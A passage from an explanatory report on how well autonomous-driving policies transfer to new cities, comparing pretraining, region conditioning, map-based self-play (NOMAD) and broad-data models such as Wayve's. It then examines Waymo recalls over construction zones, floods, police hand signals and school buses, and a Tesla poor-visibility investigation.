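The LAW model above processes images with a network called Swin, which was first trained to classify labelled photographs. Naeinian and colleagues tried replacing Swin with networks trained without labels, an approach called self-supervised pretraining. One such method, I-JEPA, hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts from the rest. The team applied self-supervised pretraining to both general photographs and nuScenes driving images.

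| Image network and its pretraining | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Path error ratio | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Path error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 9.77 | 0.87 m, 0.58% | 1.11 m, 0.62% | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, general photographs | 0.59 m, 0.29% | 3.61 m, 5.00% | 6.12 | 0.73 m, 0.37% | 5.60 m, 3.49% | 7.67 |
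| I-JEPA, wide driving images | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 1.20 | 2.50 m, 3.74% | 3.50 m, 6.53% | 1.40 |
| I-JEPA, square driving images | 0.63 m, 0.31% | 3.93 m, 3.22% | 6.24 | 0.73 m, 0.46% | 0.62 m, 0.25% | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, general photographs | 2.38 m, 2.01% | 3.50 m, 3.48% | 1.47 | 3.69 m, 3.90% | 3.80 m, 6.80% | 1.03 |

(The first city is where the model trained and the second where the team tested it. The percentages are collision rates.)

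The paper's main remedy is I-JEPA pretrained on wide driving images, which cuts the Boston-to-Singapore ratio from 9.77 to 1.20. Its path error in Singapore also falls, to 0.95 metres, close to the 0.87 metres of the Swin model trained there. But in Boston, where it was trained, it collides twice as often as the Swin model. When I-JEPA is trained in Singapore instead, its path error is 2.50 metres there and 3.50 metres in Boston. The ratio of 1.40 is low only because the error in Singapore is so large.

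DINOv2, another self-supervised method, is the clearest example of this problem. Its Singapore-trained version has a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03, even though its errors are almost four metres in both cities. A model that ignored its cameras and always planned the same path could get a similar ratio.

When a model's error in its home city is very low, the ratio of its error in a new city to its home error can be large even if it outperforms other models there. SparseDrive's collision rate rose about 51-fold, from 0.01% in Boston to 0.51% in the worst Singapore district, yet the Swin model's rate in Singapore was twelve times higher than SparseDrive's. Judging a transfer therefore requires the errors themselves and, ideally, those of a model trained in the test city.

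How well the remedy works also depends on details that should matter little. With square driving images, I-JEPA transfers badly from Boston to Singapore and very well from Singapore to Boston, the reverse of its results with wide images. This happens whether or not the image network keeps training along with the planner. Among networks trained in Singapore without pretraining, a large one had an error of 0.68 metres in Boston and a small one had an error of 3.81 metres. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A supplementary table lists the main remedy's home error as 1.38 metres instead of 0.79, which leaves the ratio of 1.20 in doubt.

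The remedy may not be strictly zero-shot transfer. The pretraining used nuScenes images, and the paper does not say that the team removed those from Singapore, the test city. If they stayed in, the image network had already trained on the city's streets, though without labels or driving paths.

### What path error can show about safety

Two of the Boston-trained models had almost identical path errors in Singapore, 5.86 metres for the Swin model and 5.87 metres for a version of I-JEPA, but their collision rates were 6.19% and 1.76%. A small path error can cause a collision if the plan is half a metre too far left and clips a parked van, while a plan to wait at a junction that the human driver crossed is many metres off and may hit nothing.

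The collision rate is also limited because the other road users only repeat their recorded movements. A plan to drive on the wrong side of an empty street counts as collision-free if nobody comes the other way within three seconds. A tenfold rise in path error is good evidence that a model has stopped working properly, but it does not show how often the car would crash.

### Four cities compared

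Naeinian and colleagues also tested TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, in the four NAVSIM cities. The table gives its PDMS when it used an ordinary image network already trained on labelled photographs.

| Training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities (100 hours) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas (73 hours) | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
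| Boston (12 hours) | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh (10 hours) | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore (6 hours) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

The model trained only in Las Vegas scored 14 points lower in Boston and 21 points lower in Pittsburgh than the model trained on all four cities. Unfamiliar road layouts and local traffic probably caused these gaps, along with the smaller amount of training data. Switching sides of the road cannot be the cause, because traffic keeps right in all three American cities.

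Even in Singapore, the Singapore-trained model scored no better than the American-trained ones, presumably because it had only six hours of driving to learn from. Local recordings seem to help most when a model is also trained on plenty of driving from elsewhere. The test scores from Singapore should be treated with caution, because the scenes come from only 13 drives and PDMS has no penalty for driving on the wrong side.

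Self-supervised pretraining had mixed results. Pretraining on driving images with one method raised the Boston-trained camera-only planner's average score in the other three cities from 54.0 to 59.2. When the planner used lidar, the same pretraining lowered the Singapore-trained version's average from 48.9 to 33.8.

### The other side of the road

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by imitation on 3,200 nine-second scenarios from Boston. In closed-loop tests in Singapore, it reached its goal in 42% of cases. The policy receives lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles as data instead of camera images, so the look of a city can't affect it.

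The change of city explains only part of that low figure, because a policy trained the same way on Singapore data reached only 55%. The change accounts for about 13 points, and the rest of the shortfall reflects how little data the policies had. When the Boston policy failed in Singapore, it usually left the road (36.0% of all scenarios) or ran out of time (20.5%). Collisions occurred in only 3.9% of scenarios.

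When the Singapore policy drove in Boston, collisions occurred in 11.2% of scenarios, and driving on the left clearly caused some of them. In one scene, a car kept left, entered the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. The simulation may understate this danger because the same policy drives every moving car. Two cars that both keep left can pass each other safely, but a human driver in Boston would keep right.

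The Boston policy's failures in Singapore come from more than the change in driving side. When Wang and colleagues mirrored Singapore's map so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rate barely improved. They also found that retraining on the local map helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right, as between cities that drive on opposite sides.

An experiment in *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) supports this. In Singapore, a planner's path was on average 8.64 metres to one side of the recorded one. Further training on data from Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas cut this to 5.60 metres, which is still wider than a lane. The error fell even though the planner could not have learned to keep left from those cities, where traffic keeps right.

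*TerraZero* (2026) describes a driving policy that showed no measurable loss in performance when it moved from right-hand to left-hand traffic. The policy learned by reinforcement in simulation, driving among copies of itself and scripted road users, without any recordings of human driving. In Singapore, a version trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for how closely its movements matched real traffic, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. Each score comes from about 100 scenarios.

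This policy's maps include each lane's direction of travel, and its reward favours moving along the lane. A policy that has learned to follow the lane's direction will keep left in Singapore without having practised it. An imitation policy trained in Boston learns from drivers who both follow the lane and keep right, and the recordings don't show which habit applies in other countries. But learning from rewards is not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy further practice against copies of itself in Boston, with no reward for following the lane, it improved only partly in Singapore.

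TerraZero also avoids much of the difficulty of a real street because it receives the exact lane structure. A car that relies on cameras would have to work out each lane's direction from road markings, signs and other traffic, even when the paint is worn or a parked lorry blocks the view.

We learn much less from these experiments about other local rules, because none of them separately measures whether a transferred model turns right on red where that is illegal, or gives way correctly at an unfamiliar kind of junction. A model could break such rules and still score well on path error and PDMS, as long as it stayed near the recorded path and hit nothing.

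## How a driving policy is adapted to a new place

A driving policy trained on Boston recordings reached its goal in only 42% of simulated Singapore scenarios. To operate in Singapore, a developer has four main options, which differ mostly in what data someone must first collect there.

| Route | What it needs from the new place | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on local driving | Recordings of people driving there | It trains further on the recordings |
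| Conditioning on region | Recordings from there, labelled by region | It receives the region as an extra input |
| Practice on the local map | A lane-level map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density | It practises in a simulator built from the map |
| Training on very broad data | Ideally nothing | Nothing, if the training data already covered similar places |

### Retraining on local driving

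The standard practice is to send out cars with human drivers, record their driving and train the policy further on the recordings. Wang and colleagues, who ran the Boston-to-Singapore test, call this slow and expensive. They give the example of Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, which was about to start collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers in April 2025.

It isn't clear how many hours of driving data a new city requires. Eight hours were too few for Wang and colleagues' Singapore-trained imitation policy, which succeeded only 55% of the time. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve, a British company that develops an end-to-end model for carmakers and robotaxis, collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, and its system then approached its British performance on city streets and highways.

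That is the company's own assessment, and such claims are hard to use without a baseline. EVMagz reports that Wayve claimed a 275% gain in Japan after adding a small share of Japanese data, but does not say what the starting point was. A car that went from needing human help every kilometre to needing it every 3.75 kilometres would also have improved by 275%, but would still need help too often to drive alone.

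Adding local recordings to a shared training set can also introduce contradictory examples. If drivers turn right on red in one city and wait in another, the examples conflict unless the policy's input identifies the city.

### Conditioning on region

The obvious remedy is to tell the policy where it is. In 2023, Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, did this with an imitation policy of the form

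(w₁, …, w₅) = π(I, c, v, g)

where I is the camera image, c a navigation command such as "turn left", v the car's speed and g the region. The output is five points along the planned path, covering the next 2.5 seconds. Only g is new. It selects a list of numbers that the network has learned for that region, and the network uses them to weight 512 features extracted from the image. The same view can therefore lead to different plans in different cities, while most of the network is shared, so practice at stopping for pedestrians in one city also helps in the others.

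The team combined three public datasets from 11 locations. Their policy beat ordinary imitation policies by over 14% in open-loop tests and 30% in closed-loop tests in CARLA. Parts of the network also specialised in left-hand or right-hand traffic, although nobody had programmed that distinction.

This makes better use of recordings from many places but still requires them. A twelfth city has no learned list of numbers. The developer could borrow a similar city's list, but would have to know which cities are similar in the ways that matter.

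Someone also has to decide how large a region is. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting a general policy with a separate reward model for each country, reflecting its laws and customs. They argue that one behaviour for the whole world is neither realistic nor appropriate, which must be right for rules such as turning on red. They report no experiments, though, and countries seem too coarse a unit. Zhu and colleagues give two examples of differences within the United States that a country label would miss. New York City bans right turns on red, which are legal in much of the country, and drivers turning left in Pittsburgh often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

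A driving policy may not need recordings of local driving to adapt to written traffic rules. Wang and colleagues describe LLaDA, a system in which a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. But a traffic code doesn't describe the shape of each junction or how to steer smoothly through it, so a policy has to learn these from the local roads.

### Practice on the local map

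NOMAD, a research method that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, gives a driving policy the road layout of a new place but no recordings of driving there. The team has tested it only in simulation.

It starts with the Boston imitation policy, which chooses ten times a second how far the car should move and turn.

A program then generates traffic on the Singapore map. It draws a traffic density from a citywide distribution to set the number of vehicles in each scene. It places them at random along the lanes, facing the direction of travel, with at least five metres or 1.2 seconds of driving between them. Most start somewhat below the speed limit. Each moving car gets a goal further along its lane or a connecting one, typically about nine seconds' drive away. The program makes eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of map, or 25,600 in total. The scenes contain only starting positions,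 speeds and goals, so there is no human path to copy.

Next, the policy practises through self-play, in which copies of it drive every moving car at once. Each copy reacts to what is around its own car, and all of them contribute to training the same network. A car receives +1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. The reward does not cover giving way, red lights or which side of the road to drive on. The policy presumably learns to keep left because the cars start in left-hand lanes with goals further along them, and a car that drifts right meets oncoming traffic.

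A reward this simple invites odd driving. A car that lurches down the street and reaches its goal scores as well as one that drives smoothly. NOMAD therefore penalises the policy for moving away from the Boston policy it started as. Training maximises

J(θ) = J_reward(θ) − λ × (average over time of D)

D = Σ π₀(a|o) × ln(π₀(a|o) / π_θ(a|o))

Here π₀ is the original Boston policy, π_θ is the one in training, and π(a|o) is the probability that a policy takes action a when it receives observation o. The sum runs over all possible actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ is its weight, which the team set to 0.08.

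Suppose the Boston policy, approaching a blind bend, slows down with probability 0.9 and holds its speed with probability 0.1. If the new policy does the same, D is 0. If it slows only half the time, D is 0.37, and if it slows one time in a hundred, D is 3.8. So the policy can try something new with little penalty, as long as it doesn't abandon what Boston drivers usually did. With a larger λ, the cars moved more like human drivers but reached fewer goals.

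#### What the practice achieved

Success means coming within two metres of the goal within nine seconds. Realism measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the cars' speeds, gaps and positions on the road match those of the recorded Singapore drivers.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Holding speed and direction | 19% | 0.615 |
| Imitation, Boston recordings | 42% | 0.679 |
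| Imitation, Singapore recordings | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, in the policy's units | 88% | 0.806 |

The NOMAD ranges cover versions saved at different points in training. A typical version succeeds in just over 90% of cases, with a realism of about 0.765. Human drivers succeed every time in their original drives. The last row shows those drives after the team rounded every movement to the fixed steps the policy can choose from, which made many miss the two-metre target, so scoring higher than that row doesn't make NOMAD better than a human driver.

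The largest improvement was in failures where the car left the road, which fell from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The collision figures leave out cases where the car hit something but still reached its goal, because those count as successes. Most of the remaining failures occur because the car runs out of time. When the policy was adapted from Singapore to Boston with the same settings, the failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

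Although overall realism rose, the part of the score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from 0.51 to 0.42, while the part for road edges rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87. NOMAD's cars stay on Singapore's roads much better than the Boston policy's did, but they speed up, brake and steer less like people. Without the Boston policy as a starting point and anchor, practice produced 99% success but a realism of only 0.65 to 0.70.

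### Where the other drivers come from

Every other moving car in the simulator is a copy of the policy in training. The copies can still learn local habits that result from the map, such as driving carefully through a narrow lane. But they cannot learn a city's conventions from the simulator, such as flashing headlights to let someone merge or expecting a gap that drivers elsewhere would not offer. The KL penalty makes these conventions even harder to learn, because it keeps the policy close to the habits of Boston drivers.

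Human mistakes are missing too. Early in practice the copies drive off the road and into each other, but these errors come from incomplete training, not from distraction or from misjudging a gap when tired. The reward then trains the errors away, so by the end each car practises mostly among others that drive as well as it does.

The practice traffic is also sparse. The typical generated scene has four vehicles, each an average of 124 metres from its nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded Singapore scenes. All the vehicles in the typical generated scene are moving, while half of those in the typical recorded scene are standing still. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues fairly present this difference as evidence that they hadn't tailored the practice to the test, but it also means that the policy gets little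 practice at getting through queues of traffic.

There were two tests of whether the policy depends on its partners. In one, copies from separate training runs drove together, and the success rate barely changed (for one version, it was 92.7% with and without this mixing). That rules out conventions that work only among copies from the same run. The result is limited evidence of how the policy would drive among humans, because all the runs started from the same Boston policy and used the same reward.

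In the other test, which is more relevant here, one car used the policy while all the others repeated their recorded human movements. Its success rate fell but stayed far above the unadapted policy's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to merge and yield in ways that depend on other drivers cooperating. But the replayed cars can't react to the car using the policy, so the test can't show whether the failures came from the policy relying too much on cooperation or from the traffic being unresponsive.

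#### How much local recordings would add

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with the eight hours of Singapore recordings, first by imitation and then by the same kind of practice, using both recorded and generated scenes. This policy did only modestly better than NOMAD. They conclude that practice on the map provides most of the benefit of local recordings.

This seems right for learning the roads, but the comparison can't show much about learning how local drivers behave. In the main test, the policy under test drives every moving car, so a policy that has learned how Singapore drivers behave never encounters any. Such a short set of recordings would also contain few rare manoeuvres. Local recordings are probably valuable mostly for encounters with other people, and this test has very few of those.

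NOMAD also used some local data. The nuPlan maps lacked speed limits, so the team substituted the highest starting speed among the recorded vehicles in each piece of map. It also estimated traffic density from recordings. A developer could get both figures from other sources. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference to the results, but large errors lowered the success rate.

More importantly, all the Singapore scenarios come from one district, so the policy practised on the same road network that the team tested it on. That suits a method that assumes the developer has the map, but it doesn't show how the policy would drive on a street that the map omits or shows wrongly. Some of the recorded failures give a hint, because they involved features missing from the maps. The maps don't mark kerbside parking, so the generator couldn't put parked cars where they would really stand,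 and the policy drove so cautiously beside a row of them that it ran out of time. Cars that started in an unmapped car park drove erratically.

NOMAD has no cameras, so it doesn't correct a detector that labels minibuses as cars. Wang and colleagues don't claim it is ready for the road, and they list driving culture as future work.

### One model for many countries

The remaining approach is to train on so many places that a new one rarely differs much from those in the training data. Public data for this was scarce until NVIDIA created the PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset in October 2025. It holds 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, including driving at night and in snow and fog, all recorded on planned collection drives. NVIDIA's counts of 20-second clips show how uneven the dataset is.

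| Country | Clips | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 155,360 | 863 | 50% |
| Germany | 45,673 | 254 | 15% |
| The other 23 countries together | 109,862 | 610 | 35% |
| Bulgaria, the smallest of these | 954 | 5 | 0.3% |

The average city contributes about 40 minutes of data. That may be enough to learn what Bulgarian road signs look like, but a manoeuvre that drivers there make once a day could easily be missing.

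The dataset covers every European Union country except Ireland, Malta and Cyprus, the three where traffic keeps left. Traffic keeps right in all 25 countries in the dataset, so a developer adapting a policy to London or Singapore would find a great variety of streets but no examples of driving on the left. NuPlan has a similar number of hours of driving from only four cities, but it includes some left-hand traffic.

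Companies train on much more data. NVIDIA trained its driving model, Alpamayo, on 80,000 hours of video, according to the company's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026), which does not break the total down by country.

#### Wayve's test in 500 cities

Wayve has made the boldest claims for this approach. In 2025 it set out to drive in 500 cities with one model, without retraining it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports on the first 90 cities, which were on three continents and were driven in 90 days. The cars used no high-definition maps and drove for over 10,000 hours with a person supervising, about half of that in dense urban areas. Wayve had no earlier data for 14% of the cities, and only sparse data from carmakers and other partners for another 47%.

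Wayve (2026) reports that by February 2026 it had tested its driving model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. It calls all of these drives "zero-shot", meaning that it did no fine-tuning for a particular city before testing there. Of these cities, 219 meet the stricter definition, which allows no training data from the place. Wayve counts 260 more with under 10 kilometres of local driving and 81 with under 100. The three groups add up to 560, so either the total was well above 500 or the groups overlap. Either way, the model had no training data from roughly two-fifths of the cities.

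A new city also differs less from this model's training data than Singapore did from the Boston policy's. Wayve's own fleets collect data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the model has trained on both left-hand and right-hand traffic. The full training set spans more than 70 countries. It probably includes signs and lane markings like Italy's, even though an unfamiliar town in northern Italy may differ from anything in it. Wang and colleagues also interpret Wayve's results as showing that a large model can manage cities that resemble its training data, while places with very different traffic still need local recordings.

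The hours and the number of cities show how much and how widely the cars drove, but how well they drove is harder to judge, because neither announcement states how often the supervisor took over or how many crashes and near misses there were. A car could complete a tour of 90 cities even if its supervisor took over twice an hour. Wayve also does not explain how it chose the routes. The most useful comparison would be between the takeover rate in the 219 new cities and the rate on comparable roads in London or Stuttgart, which Wayve must have the data to calculate.

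Outside observers have seen little more. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a ride on a December morning at the company's invitation. Dickmann, an engineering consultant with two decades in the field, was sceptical beforehand and came away impressed. On a tight left turn in an old town centre, with a van approaching, the car slowed early, kept to the right and got through without making the van brake hard. To Dickmann, the driving felt "recognisably German". But this was one ride on a dry morning, and Leonberg is on the edge of Stuttgart, where Wayve has its German test fleet, so any local driving habits the car had picked up probably came from local recordings.

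Wayve's first public ride service also operates in a familiar city. In September 2026 the company began offering supervised rides in London through Uber (Wayve, 2026). London is one of the four places where Wayve's own fleets collect training data, so the service doesn't test how well the model drives in an unfamiliar city. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Britain had created a permit for driverless taxis in May, but the service doesn't use it. The driver's presence therefore doesn't show how often the system needs help.

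## Road works, floods and police signals: conditions that robotaxis handled badly

A robotaxi can also fail on a street it has driven thousands of times if conditions there change. Workers may close a traffic lane with cones so they can stand in it, or a police officer may signal drivers to stop at a green light. The car has to notice these temporary instructions and follow them instead of the usual lane markings, traffic signals and map.

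Stating an operational design domain doesn't solve this problem. The domain may include freeways, and a closure can appear on one overnight. A developer could exclude closed lanes, but the car would still have to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

The best-documented cases come from Waymo's recalls, which concern deployed robotaxis, not research models. Waymo's training data is secret. The company writes its own recall reports and files them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In its reports on road works, floods and school buses, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, although it gave a partial explanation elsewhere in some of them. It does not mention training data in any of the three. A recall rarely takes these cars off the road, because Waymo owns them all and can change their software or operating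 limits within days.

At least five kinds of fault could put a car in a closed lane, and they can look the same from outside.

| Possible cause | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing training examples | The network has trained on few closures with this arrangement of cones, signs and lights |
| Faulty perception | The network has trained on plenty of similar closures but misses this one, perhaps because a lorry hides the cones |
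| Outdated map | The map shows a ramp as open because nobody has entered the closure |
| Planning rule | The car detects the cones but gives more weight to something else, such as a vehicle drifting towards it |
| Remote operations | The car asks a person at a remote centre for help and gets a wrong answer |

These causes can combine. A network trained on few night-time closures is more likely to miss one, but an up-to-date map might still keep the car away from it.

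### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road authorities had planned the construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

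On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault. For instance, if a lorry drifted towards the car, the planner might treat a gap in the cones as an escape route. The second is a perception fault. Waymo doesn't say which explanation applies to which car, what the other hazards were, or why the system failed to recognise the zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026), but either fault could fit his description.

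Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. By 29 June it had updated all of them with software designed to recognise construction zones better, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote help for a car that had entered one.

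The operational changes suggest that Waymo's information about planned closures had been incomplete, at least in Phoenix. The company had recalled its map once before, along with its software, in June 2024 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024)). But the remedy doesn't show whether training data was to blame, because engineers can improve recognition either by training on more examples of closures or by having the car treat a few cones as a closure even when it is less certain.

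#### The failures return

Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July.

The new software didn't end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars did so that same week.

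A day after the Route 101 incident, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, often to clear the road ahead. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way. A traffic break may have no cones or signs, so drivers have to infer the instruction from how the patrol cars move. The Waymo car may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles and looked for a way round them, but neither Waymo nor the regulators have published a cause.

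On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and had continued to do so despite the corrective measures that followed 18 May. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets. To return to freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

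Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway driving in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed lanes and keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

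#### How serious the incidents were

Eleven incidents is a small number for a service that provides over half a million trips a week, but Waymo hasn't published how many of those trips use freeways. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software made such incidents rarer.

The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring. If each entry had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance that eleven independent entries led to none. The DMV was also concerned about exposure. A worker behind a row of cones relies on traffic staying out, and may have no time to react to a car that enters.

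The incidents also cluster by date. Waymo's documents give dates or date ranges for 24 entries into closed ramps or lanes in 2026, and 15 of them happened on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. If one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too, because the cars run much the same software. Human drivers also misread closures, but the next driver is less likely to repeat the mistake. However, an operator that notices the first entry can reroute the rest of its fleet if it acts fast enough.

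### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping. The recall for this defect covered 3,791 cars.

The car detected the water and identified it as a possible danger, so its perception worked at least in part. The fault seems to lie in how it responded. Stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, which might be why the car only slowed, but Waymo doesn't give a reason. The car may also have misjudged the depth. More training images of floods would help it judge depth, but they wouldn't help if the planner gave too little weight to a correct warning.

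Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-based controls and changes to its maps. This remedy was temporary, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the permanent one. The original report, dated 6 May, lists a single incident, so it can't show whether the failure happened again. Weather-based controls also don't cover floods with other causes, such as a burst water main on a dry day.

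### An officer hidden from view

The second November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped.

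This suggests that the car recognised the signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. A human driver who has been told to wait usually keeps waiting when a bus passes between them and the officer. It isn't known whether the system couldn't retain the instruction or retained it but gave a green light priority, and the two faults would need different repairs. A recording of an officer's signals is of little use for training a model to handle a blocked view unless something blocks the view in the recording.

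Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. No repeat is known, but such encounters are rare and the update is only a month old.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. On most two-lane roads, traffic in both directions must stop until the signals end, which usually takes less than a minute.

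In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then turned across the front of the bus, passed near children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). By December, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars.

Waymo did explain this failure, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its system has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The company says the feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September then changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system could classify a Waymo car waiting at a school bus as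 blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

The car had already stopped or started stopping in these cases, so its first response to the bus was generally correct. The failure came from a planning rule that worked badly with a new prediction method. The change may have involved retraining on different data, but Waymo doesn't say so. The rule and the prediction method could each have passed their own tests and still failed together.

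Waymo corrected the priority in a software update that reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, then filed the recall in December. The violations continued, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports one on 1 December. Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December a car moved through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

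#### A wrong answer from Michigan

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote assistance agent's wrong answer. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. It then prompted the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

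The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described these events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain what the agent could see, how long the agent had to decide, or why the car's software was uncertain. The November software update could not have prevented this failure by itself. It stopped the car from moving out of other vehicles' way, but this time the car moved because a person had told it that the signals were off.

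Human drivers often do this too. Three cars passed the bus while the Waymo was waiting, a fourth passed before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo past the bus. The Austin district has recorded thousands of violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. A robotaxi could break this law less often than people do and still have a defect that its developer should fix.

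#### What NHTSA is now checking

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and almost a year followed in which more incidents could occur. A fair comparison would use incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, but NHTSA is keeping even the total number of incidents confidential.

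Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has further improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. A car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, so a lack of citations doesn't show that the violations have stopped.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency sought to determine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

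Poor visibility differs from a closed lane because the usual road layout and rules still apply, but the road is hard to make out in the camera images. A system can still behave safely if it recognises that its images have become unreliable and slows down or alerts the driver early. Missing training examples could contribute to a failure, but so could the limits of the cameras or a late warning. It isn't possible to tell these causes apart from the crashes alone.

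Human supervision is also weakest in some of these conditions. In fog, the driver who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes can't see far either. In low sun, the driver may see better than the cameras but still has to notice that the car hasn't reacted and brake in time.

### Barring the condition or teaching the car to handle it

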